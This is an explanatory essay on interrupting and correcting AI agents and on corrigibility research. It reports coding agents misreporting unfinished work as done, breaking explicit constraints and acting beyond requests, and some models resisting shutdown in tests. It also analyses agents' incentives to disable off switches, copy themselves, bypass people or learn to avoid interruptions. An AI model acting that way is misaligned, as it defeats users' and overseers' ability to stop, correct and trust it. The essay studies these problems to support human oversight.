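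Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The last column below shows which of the four messages is closest to each reason, though some matches are only approximate.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Nearest message |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Do it differently |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Stop |
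| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | Stop, or let me do this part |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | Let me do this part |
| The requirements had changed | 5% | Do it differently |

People who press "stop" most often want the agent to do the task differently. "Undo" is not on the list, perhaps because developers undo changes themselves. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that developers were most likely to take over when an agent had done more than they asked, and suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to reverse.

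Interruptions are only a small part of users' disagreement with software agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. These developers interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, but after 45.7 percent they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, so developers had little time to interrupt and lost little by waiting. Waiting takes much longer in the longest turns, as one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

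Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked questions in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than people interrupted them, a gap that surprised the researchers. The two studies had different users and may have counted questions differently.

### Approving without looking

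Asking permission before every action does not solve the problem, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of them. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67 percent among the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70 percent) than those who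 did not (43 percent), and the difference held after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

These developers approve requests out of habit, like the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel whenever a reminder appeared. A habitual click is about as weak a sign of agreement as silence from a robot arm's user who is looking at a phone. Anthropic has now made a mode without manual review the default on most of its plans, and reports that the mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Because users have fewer requests to approve, they depend more on being able to interrupt the agent.

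### Changing the instruction halfway

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models that were solving mathematics and programming problems, at points between 10 and 90 percent of the way through their reasoning.

| Interruption | Typical failure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
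| Answer now | The model went on reasoning inside its answer, sometimes in code comments | Answers ten times as long |
| Answer faster | The model dropped its reasoning almost at once | Accuracy down 30% |
| The problem has changed | The model doubted the change and kept to the original problem | Accuracy down 60% |

In one programming problem, judges could award scores from 0 upward until an update set the minimum score to 1. The model detected the contradiction and alternated between treating the original text and the update as correct.

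The model had some reason to question whether the update came from the user, because the researchers had inserted it into the model's own reasoning. When they added a sentence in the model's voice saying it had verified that the user sent the update, the problem disappeared on the easier mathematics sets and shrank on the harder problems. Sending the update as an ordinary user message also worked better than inserting it without that sentence. Part of the difficulty was therefore identifying the source of the update. Adding such a sentence is a poor long-term solution, since a web page could include the same sentence to trick an agent that reads it. The software around the model can label the user's messages instead, because it receives the user's input directly.

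The main results come from fairly small open models, because commercial services do not let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning. The best models of late 2026 may do much better.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents that act on websites, where the effects of earlier actions remain. Each of their 165 tasks began with an incomplete, mistaken or overly detailed request. When the agent was 60 percent of the way through, it received a message that added, revised or withdrew a requirement. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user added that the trip started at a place called Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the route form and reported times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. To act on a correction,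 rather than just acknowledge it, an agent has to find everything it has already done that depended on the old instruction.

When a user interrupted with a message that added a requirement, the share of tasks completed within 30 further actions ranged from 23 percent for Mistral Large 3 to about 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Most successes came within the first ten actions. It is hard to tell how many failures the interruption caused, because the comparison runs never received the message. A fairer comparison would give the agent the full request from the start. Opus also solved 22 of the 165 tasks without receiving the added requirement, although the researchers had intended every message to be essential.

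Opus's success rate rose from 21 percent after one interruption to 42 percent after three. Each message supplied a missing piece of the task, so the increase does not show that interruption itself helps an agent. The benchmark covers only interruptions that tell the agent to do the task differently, and does not test whether it stops, undoes its work or yields to the user.

### Predicting when a user will step in

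An agent that could predict when its user was about to intervene could ask the user first. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan et al., 2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a web agent they could pause or override. People stepped in to fix errors, to add preferences they had not thought to mention (such as a brand of toothpaste), and to operate menus that the agent could not.

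People intervened in different ways. Some rarely stepped in at all. Others stepped in early, fixed one thing and handed control back. A third group alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. The same click on a page can therefore come from someone who wants the agent to continue from there or from someone who plans to finish the task themselves.

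The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene. People intervened at about 15 percent of the steps in the test data, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 85.3 percent of the time. The best trained model, a version of Google's Gemma, had the same accuracy. It did predict some interventions correctly, but its F1 score for them, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed interventions and false alarms, was only 0.30. The reported improvement of 61 to 63 percent is a gain in percentage points over the same models before training, when they did far worse than always predicting "no".

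Even a weak predictor may be useful, because a needless question does little harm. Guo and colleagues built one into the agent, which then asked for input only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8 percent higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version. But only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the researchers did not assign people to versions at random.

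Another approach is to correct the agent before the person has to. *Wink* (2026) describes a second automated system that detects when a coding agent has departed from its instructions and redirects it. In a live test on a service used by thousands of developers, engineers intervened less often per session. This is an improvement if the agent needed less correcting, but engineers may also watch less closely when a second system is monitoring the agent.

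### How far a correction reaches

Suppose the developer with the sign-up form types, "Don't change the database." This might apply only to the change the agent was about to make, to the rest of the form task, or to every later task on the project. The update rule for the robot arms in the previous section applied each push to the rest of the movement, but a coding agent has to decide how widely to apply the instruction. It also has to store the instruction if it is to remember it next week.

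Tang and colleagues come closest to providing evidence on scope. They used an AI model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back, and found 16,118. In 38 percent of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents continued to do so after repeated complaints, for example by marking tasks done before the developer had approved them. In about 4 percent, the agent seemed to have lost earlier context and, for example, returned to a previous visual style. In 10 percent, the agent did more than the developer had asked, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

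A session was also more likely to include such an episode if the previous session on the same project had one (52 percent, compared with 34 percent otherwise). Corrections that fail to carry over could explain this pattern, but so could a difficult project or a demanding developer. The logs do not record how broadly developers meant their corrections to apply, so the rate of scope errors is unknown.

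The cost of a wrong guess depends on its direction. Let q be the probability that the developer meant the correction to apply broadly, N the cost of applying it too narrowly, and B the cost of applying it too broadly. The expected costs are

narrow reading: q × N

broad reading: (1 − q) × B

Asking is worthwhile if it takes less of the developer's time than either. The figures in the next table are invented and show minutes of the developer's time, with a question assumed to take one minute.

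| Correction | q | N | B | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Indent with tabs" | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Apply broadly |
| "Skip the slow tests" | 0.1 | 2 | 60 | 0.2 | 54 | Apply once |
| "Leave the old customer records alone" | 0.5 | 600 | 10 | 300 | 5 | Ask |

A reasonable default is for the agent to read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. If it reads "skip the slow tests" too narrowly, the developer has to repeat the instruction, but if it reads it too broadly, a bug may reach customers because nobody ran the tests. When the developer tells it not to touch customer records, the narrow reading risks disaster, so the agent should leave all of them alone until the developer clarifies which ones are covered.

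Under this default, a month-old remark can keep an agent from doing something useful without the developer ever noticing, whereas a developer soon notices when an agent repeats a forbidden action. An agent that stores corrections should therefore show them to the user and make them easy to delete.

### Design lessons from driving

The driving studies suggest five rules for software agents. Only the last has had anything close to a direct test on software agents, and that test was small.

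| Rule | Result from driving | Evidence from software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Make stopping easy | Seven of eight drivers failed to overcome a stiff motor in time | Inferred: people rely on interrupting, but these studies compare no stopping methods |
| Stop safely if a half-finished action is dangerous | A Level 3 car may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre | Inferred |
| Show which functions remain active | Tesla's cruise control could stay on after a steering override | Inferred: developers report trouble keeping track |
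| Do not resume the disputed action unasked | After a driver brakes harder than a Level 2 system, speed control needs a separate action to resume | Inferred: logs show agents repeating rejected behavior |
| Ask when the meaning is unclear | A tight grip can mean "help more" or "help less" | Partly tested, in the 16-person trial of the web agent |

A stop command has to halt everything the agent has started. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a helper that works separately. If a stop key halts only the main agent, the subagents keep running. The surrounding software can stop them all without relying on the model to stop itself, which also avoids the failures that Wu, Miroyan and colleagues found when they asked models to wrap up.

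Stopping an agent immediately is sometimes a mistake. If an agent is moving customer records by copying them and deleting the originals, halting in the middle may leave some records in two places. Databases avoid this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Similarly, an agent told to stop could complete or reverse its current group of changes and start nothing new. Its designers should define the groups in advance, since an agent that decides for itself what is too dangerous to interrupt could put off stopping indefinitely. Theories of corrigibility address whether an agent must obey a stop regardless of what it believes.

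Lasting damage seems to be rare. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes in which the harm was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent had acted without authorization. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. Five of the 11 episodes affected systems outside the project, where an undo button is least likely to help.

The display of what is still running should come from the computer's own records, because in 23 percent of the episodes the agent had misreported its work, often by claiming that unfinished work was done. Many developers would welcome such a display, since 58 percent of those surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions and agents. Only 20 percent kept logs or audits of what their agents did.

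The rule against resuming applies only to the disputed action, not the whole task. Owners of cars with cooperative steering, which stays on when the driver steers, seem more willing to step in. Similarly, an agent that dropped the entire sign-up form whenever the developer objected to one file might discourage objections. In the opening example, the agent should finish the phone-number field if the developer still wants it, but hold off on the rewrite until told otherwise.

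Software's clearest advantage over a car is that it can ask the user questions, whereas a driver may have only a second to act and no time to answer. Of the developers surveyed, 57 percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted a check before changes to critical code. The wording matters because "Should I keep the phone-number field and drop the rewrite?" makes the developer choose between two outcomes, while "Continue?" would probably get the same automatic yes as the permission requests.

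## Corrigibility and where the comparison with driving fails

Stopping a coding agent is simple if the agent doesn't interfere with the stop key. A more capable agent might be able to disable the key, start a copy of itself elsewhere, or persuade the user not to press it. Corrigibility researchers study how to build an agent that could do these things but has no reason to.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. The system must tolerate being changed or shut down, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new system it builds must also be corrigible.

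"Corrigibility" predicts that most capable agents will resist correction by default. If programmers replace an agent's goal with a different one, the agent will probably achieve less of the original goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even if it knows that the programmers always meant to give it the other goal. It also has a reason to prevent shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because an agent sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off.

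Developers may want to correct a system because they chose a bad goal, such as winning users' approval, which rewards flattery. Training may also have taught the system something they did not intend. Or they may have changed their minds, in which case the system is working as designed but still has to accept the change.

### A shutdown button and an indifferent agent

Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which the programmers can only press a shutdown button. They want an agent that does the following:

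- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- does not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- does not press it or cause anyone else to press it;
- builds only systems that also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The last requirement rules out an agent that is safe because it does nothing. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, similarly asks that the agent pursue its goals competently.

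Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't work unless the reward is exactly right. If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it gains by blocking the shutdown button. If it expects 15 points from shutting down, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

A method called utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, sets the reward automatically. Let U_N be the agent's score for its normal goal and U_S its score for shutting down properly. The agent maximizes

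U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

where f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], and E means the expected value. The correction f makes both cases worth the same, so the agent will not pay anything to change the chance of a press.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in this approach. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery, it will not spend even a second making the machinery obey shutdown commands, because the correction term f compensates it for any loss in the shutdown utility U_S. The agent can also raise its expected score by having the button pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score without a press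 is then 10, and f raises the score with a press to 10 as well. A later variant called causal indifference produces agents that prepare for a corrective instruction without trying to influence it.

Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception, which they compare to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread. The agent would still gain from misleading people in ways the penalty does not cover.

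### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a different kind of agent, a robot that aims to benefit a particular person but is unsure what would benefit them. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

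Now let p be the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the person decides wrongly. The value of waiting is

10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a faultless person | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
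| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure gains at most 0.2 by waiting, and it loses more than that if the person errs more than about 2 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also analyze people who follow the noisily rational model, and so make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, its incentive to wait is

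Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·P(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects and σ² is its uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the true value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if Δ is positive. If lightning rather than a person sometimes switched the robot off, E[π′] would be zero, because lightning is equally likely to strike whether the robot's action is good or bad. The robot would then have a reason to protect itself.

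*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms that an AI system of this kind leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

### Information and authority

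The robot in this game waits because the person's decision gives it information. An agent could also yield because the person has the right to decide, whether or not the decision is informative. Both reasons lead to the same behavior when the robot is uncertain and the person is careful. They lead to different behavior when the robot is 99 percent sure and the person errs 5 percent of the time. Waiting then has an expected value of about 9.4 and acting 9.7, so a robot that yields only for information acts without waiting for the person. A robot that yields because the person has the right to decide still waits and accepts an expected loss of 0.3.

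Driving systems treat some human input as information and some as authority. A Waymo car can reject a remote worker's advice, which suggests that it treats the advice as information. A driver who wants to take an exit has authority over the route, even if the car correctly calculates that the other road is faster. United Nations rules give priority to a Level 2 driver's steering, whether or not the driver is right.

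*Human Control* (2023) defines a form of corrigibility in which the agent follows an overseer's shutdown instructions without improperly influencing those instructions. It proves separately that this keeps the user from harm and that it preserves human autonomy. A person may be unharmed and still lose control if a well-informed machine overrules them for their own good.

Authority depends on who is giving the instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because a toddler's decision carries little information. An explanation at least as natural is that the child's parents have the right to stop the car and the child does not.

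### When the agent is confident and wrong

Little is lost when a robot stops waiting if its confidence is justified, but a robot that is confident because of a mistake in its design is dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value applies and gives orders accordingly. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its software, which turns the −50 into +54.

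The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the average over all robots is negative. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down would forfeit 54 points. The robot's uncertainty does not help either, because it covers only things the designers listed, and they did not list a sign error.

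The average becomes positive again (0.9) if separate code carries out every shutdown command regardless of the robot's calculations. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, it does so, and the losses return.

Another objection, known as fully updated deference, applies even if the software has no bug. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game. In the first row of the table, waiting for a person who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 5.3. If the robot could disable its switch, study the person until it knew whether the action was good, and only then decide, that would be worth 6. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily to let them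 switch it off, because a robot that expects to become certain later already has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

The robot may also learn the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Like the robot arm that had no feature for the cup's angle, the system can fit all the evidence into a framework that lacks the right answer.

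Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's real uncertainty, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. The advice is sensible, but following it requires designers to anticipate their own mistakes.

A robot may never become fully certain of a person's goal, but doubt that the person's behavior cannot resolve gives it no reason to wait for their decision. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a person's action may leave doubt about their goal even if they choose perfectly. Suppose a person who wants coffee always takes out a mug, while a person who wants tea is equally likely to take out a mug or a glass. An observer who thought coffee and tea equally likely, and then sees the person take out a mug, should believe with probability 2/3 that they want coffee. If two goals call for exactly the same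 actions, watching the person will never show which goal they have. The robot would then choose the action with the best average result instead of waiting.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for its programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. Even if the system's goals are wrong, it must have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but does not show how to build one. The module would serve roughly the same purpose as a car's steering shaft, because it would work regardless of the software's output.

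### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer what they want and acts on that. People sometimes give orders that do not serve their own aims, so the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

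This advantage depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

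They also devised a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records how often its own inference, based on a single order, would have led it to the ordered action. Unless the two nearly always match, it keeps obeying. The check worked in their simulations, but Carey describes a robot that would pass it and still be wrong. If the robot's software treats two different actions as one, it will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot could pass the check and then ignore every shutdown order.

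Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The earlier numbers support this. When the robot is 99 percent sure and the person errs 5 percent of the time, obedience costs about 0.3 per decision. Now suppose there is a small chance q that the robot is faulty and that an action it rates highly is really worth −20. A faulty robot that acts at once loses 20, while one that waits loses an average of 1. Obedience is then better overall if

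19q > 0.3(1 − q)

which is true if q is above about 1.6 percent. The robot cannot do this calculation itself, because it does not know about the fault, but its designers can do it in advance. They then have an informational reason to build a robot that yields to authority.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, someone wants an AI assistant to run code that deletes files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

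| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. With the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With the new system it is worth +2, so the person agrees, and the average over all cases is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, which gives an average of 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares, because that person would wrongly stop it from running old code on an old system.

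Drivers made a similar mistake in the simulator when they resisted correct swerves around obstacles they could not see. Unlike the car, though, the assistant has time to explain. If it tells the person which code it has, the person can approve only the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to bypass the person if it can report everything it has observed.

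Partial measures to share information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant waited for both types of code when the person knew only the first digit of the version number, but when the person knew the full number, its best strategy was to run one type without asking. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect.

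All of this assumes that the person and the assistant have the same goal. An agent with the wrong goal could also conclude that its private knowledge justified bypassing people, and they would have no way to tell it from an agent with the right one. A better rule is for the agent to share what it knows and then wait for people to decide, even if it thinks bypassing them is justified.

### Ranking deference above the task

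*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds such a rule into the agent's scoring. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five shutdown requirements in every setting where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that the reward counts as good. The proposed agent therefore has five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

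The weights prevent the task from outweighing deference. If task values run from −20 to +20, weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total score by 2 × 83 = 166 points. The largest possible gain from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined is 165. The agent therefore waits whether it is 60 or 99.9 percent sure. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also lets an agent either act or ask, and the agent's incentive to ask likewise comes from learned rewards rather than from uncertainty about what people want.

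Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action, so its safety depends on the person approving. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm overall, and that a beneficial one need not be corrigible. A benefit is guaranteed only if the overseer switches the agent off whenever they expect its action to do more harm than shutdown would. Users of Claude Code, who approve nearly all of its permission requests, may not be that vigilant.

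Nayebi also extends the guarantee to agents that take many steps, but only under very restrictive conditions. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum values, where γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains for the agent if the reward comes one step later. The smallest margin cannot exceed the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that sum. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, and an agent that gives future rewards so little weight could hardly plan a long task.

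In practice, the agent also has to learn its scores from data. Nayebi's bounds allow for small errors in those scores, but Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties still applies to larger errors. For example, the truthfulness score checks that each statement is true but does not penalize a misleading selection of true statements.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

A conventional lane-centering controller does not plan ways to avoid being overridden. If the driver overrides it at one pothole, it resists with the same torque at the next, and it does not choose roads where drivers rarely intervene.

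An agent that learns from rewards might do the equivalent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) warns that if interruptions reduce an agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the button. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for going through a corridor and 7 for going around it. People stop it in the corridor half the time, and it then earns nothing. A learning method called Sarsa values each step by what the robot actually does next, including any interruptions, so it values the corridor at 5 and the robot learns to go around. Q-learning, another standard method, values each step by the best action available next, so it values the corridor at 10 and the robot keeps using it.

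Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning agents behave as if they will always act optimally in the future, so they ignore the chance that someone will change their actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies the case closest to a steering override, in which something changes the action an agent has chosen.

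The drawback of ignoring interruptions is that the robot learns nothing from them. People might stop it because the corridor floor is wet, in which case they want it to go around, or because they want to inspect it, in which case going around is evasion. The robot's route is the same in both cases, so its behavior alone does not reveal whether it has learned to avoid the wet floor or the inspection. To learn from people without resisting them, an agent has to use what a correction shows about the task without counting the interruption itself as a loss. The robot arms that learn from pushes come close to this, because they update their estimate of what the person wants and are not penalized for being pushed.

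Learned driving, in which a trained neural network chooses the car's path, weakens the contrast between cars and agents. Training a network only to imitate human drivers gives it no particular incentive to avoid being overridden. But if a developer adds a penalty for each time the driver takes over, the network could reduce takeovers either by driving better or by starting risky manoeuvres too late for the driver to react. Similarly, a web agent that predicts when its user will step in could use the prediction to ask first, or to finish before the user can object.

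### Force, time and a shared interest in avoiding a crash

The United Nations limit of 50 newtons works because force is easy to measure and is the only means a steering motor has of opposing the driver. An AI agent could resist by persuading its user, hiding what it has done or copying itself to another computer. Persuasion has no unit of measurement, and a limit on one of these methods leaves the others open.

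Steer-by-wire makes cars more like software agents because the driver's input reaches the road wheels only if a computer passes it on. No shaft connects them to the steering wheel. A steering wheel that turns easily could therefore meet a legal limit on steering force even if the software passed on little of the driver's input. The law would also have to specify how much effect the driver's steering must have.

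An agent's mistakes can also take much longer to notice than a car's. A driver who is watching can usually see or feel bad steering within seconds, but may struggle to correct it in time. An agent's user can usually take a minute to decide what to do, but may not learn for months that the agent changed the wrong records. A stop button does not help until the user knows there is a problem, and by then the agent may have built a great deal of other work on those records.

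The driver and the car's designers also share a basic aim, which is to avoid a crash. Even when the motor and the driver steer to opposite sides of an obstacle, either path would usually avoid it. An AI agent with a mistaken goal may share no such aim with its user. In Carey's example, the robot gives its highest score to the worst outcome for the person, so no compromise between them would be safe.

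Systems that learn to drive still have this common aim, but it can be less reliable. Engineers can read a conventional controller's target path from its code, but they have to infer a neural network's aims from how it drives. The network may have learned to avoid crashes only in situations like those in its training.

### When a machine may refuse to yield

Regulation 157 lets a Level 3 car suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. A software agent would do something similar if it ignored a stop command because it calculated that stopping would do harm. Corrigibility mostly forbids this, because people need the stop command most when the agent's calculations are wrong.

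The exception for cars is easier to accept because it is narrow. The regulation defines an imminent collision by how hard the car would have to brake, an authority approves the system in advance, and the car records each time it suppresses the driver's input. An agent that could ignore a stop command whenever it predicted harm would have a far broader exception and would apply it by its own judgment.

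Corrigibility allows rules about how to stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should halt its heavy machinery immediately if doing so would endanger people nearby. Designers can specify a safe stopping procedure in advance, as they do for databases, provided the agent cannot prolong it indefinitely. They can also specify who may give the command, which addresses the case of the toddler in the car.

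*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, allows Claude to object strongly to a correction through legitimate channels and to refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. But Claude may not resist oversight by lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. It should not use such means to prevent someone with the proper authority from stopping an action or pausing the model entirely, even if it disagrees.

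A model that stops on command is yielding to authority, since it must stop even if its own assessment doesn't support stopping. The rules treat a command to stop differently from a command to act, which makes sense because a mistaken stop usually does less damage than a mistaken action.

The rules still require the model to judge whether the person giving the command has legitimate authority, which it could get wrong, and whether the work is abhorrent. Permission to refuse abhorrent work could also teach it to refuse more broadly, including corrections it ought to accept. But a model that carried out every order would be easy to misuse.

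The constitution plays a large part in training Claude, but a written rule cannot guarantee what a model learns. In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down. Developers cannot measure a model's willingness to stop nearly as directly as a carmaker can measure whether a driver can overcome a steering motor. For now, developers should also keep a way to stop the model that does not depend on its cooperation.
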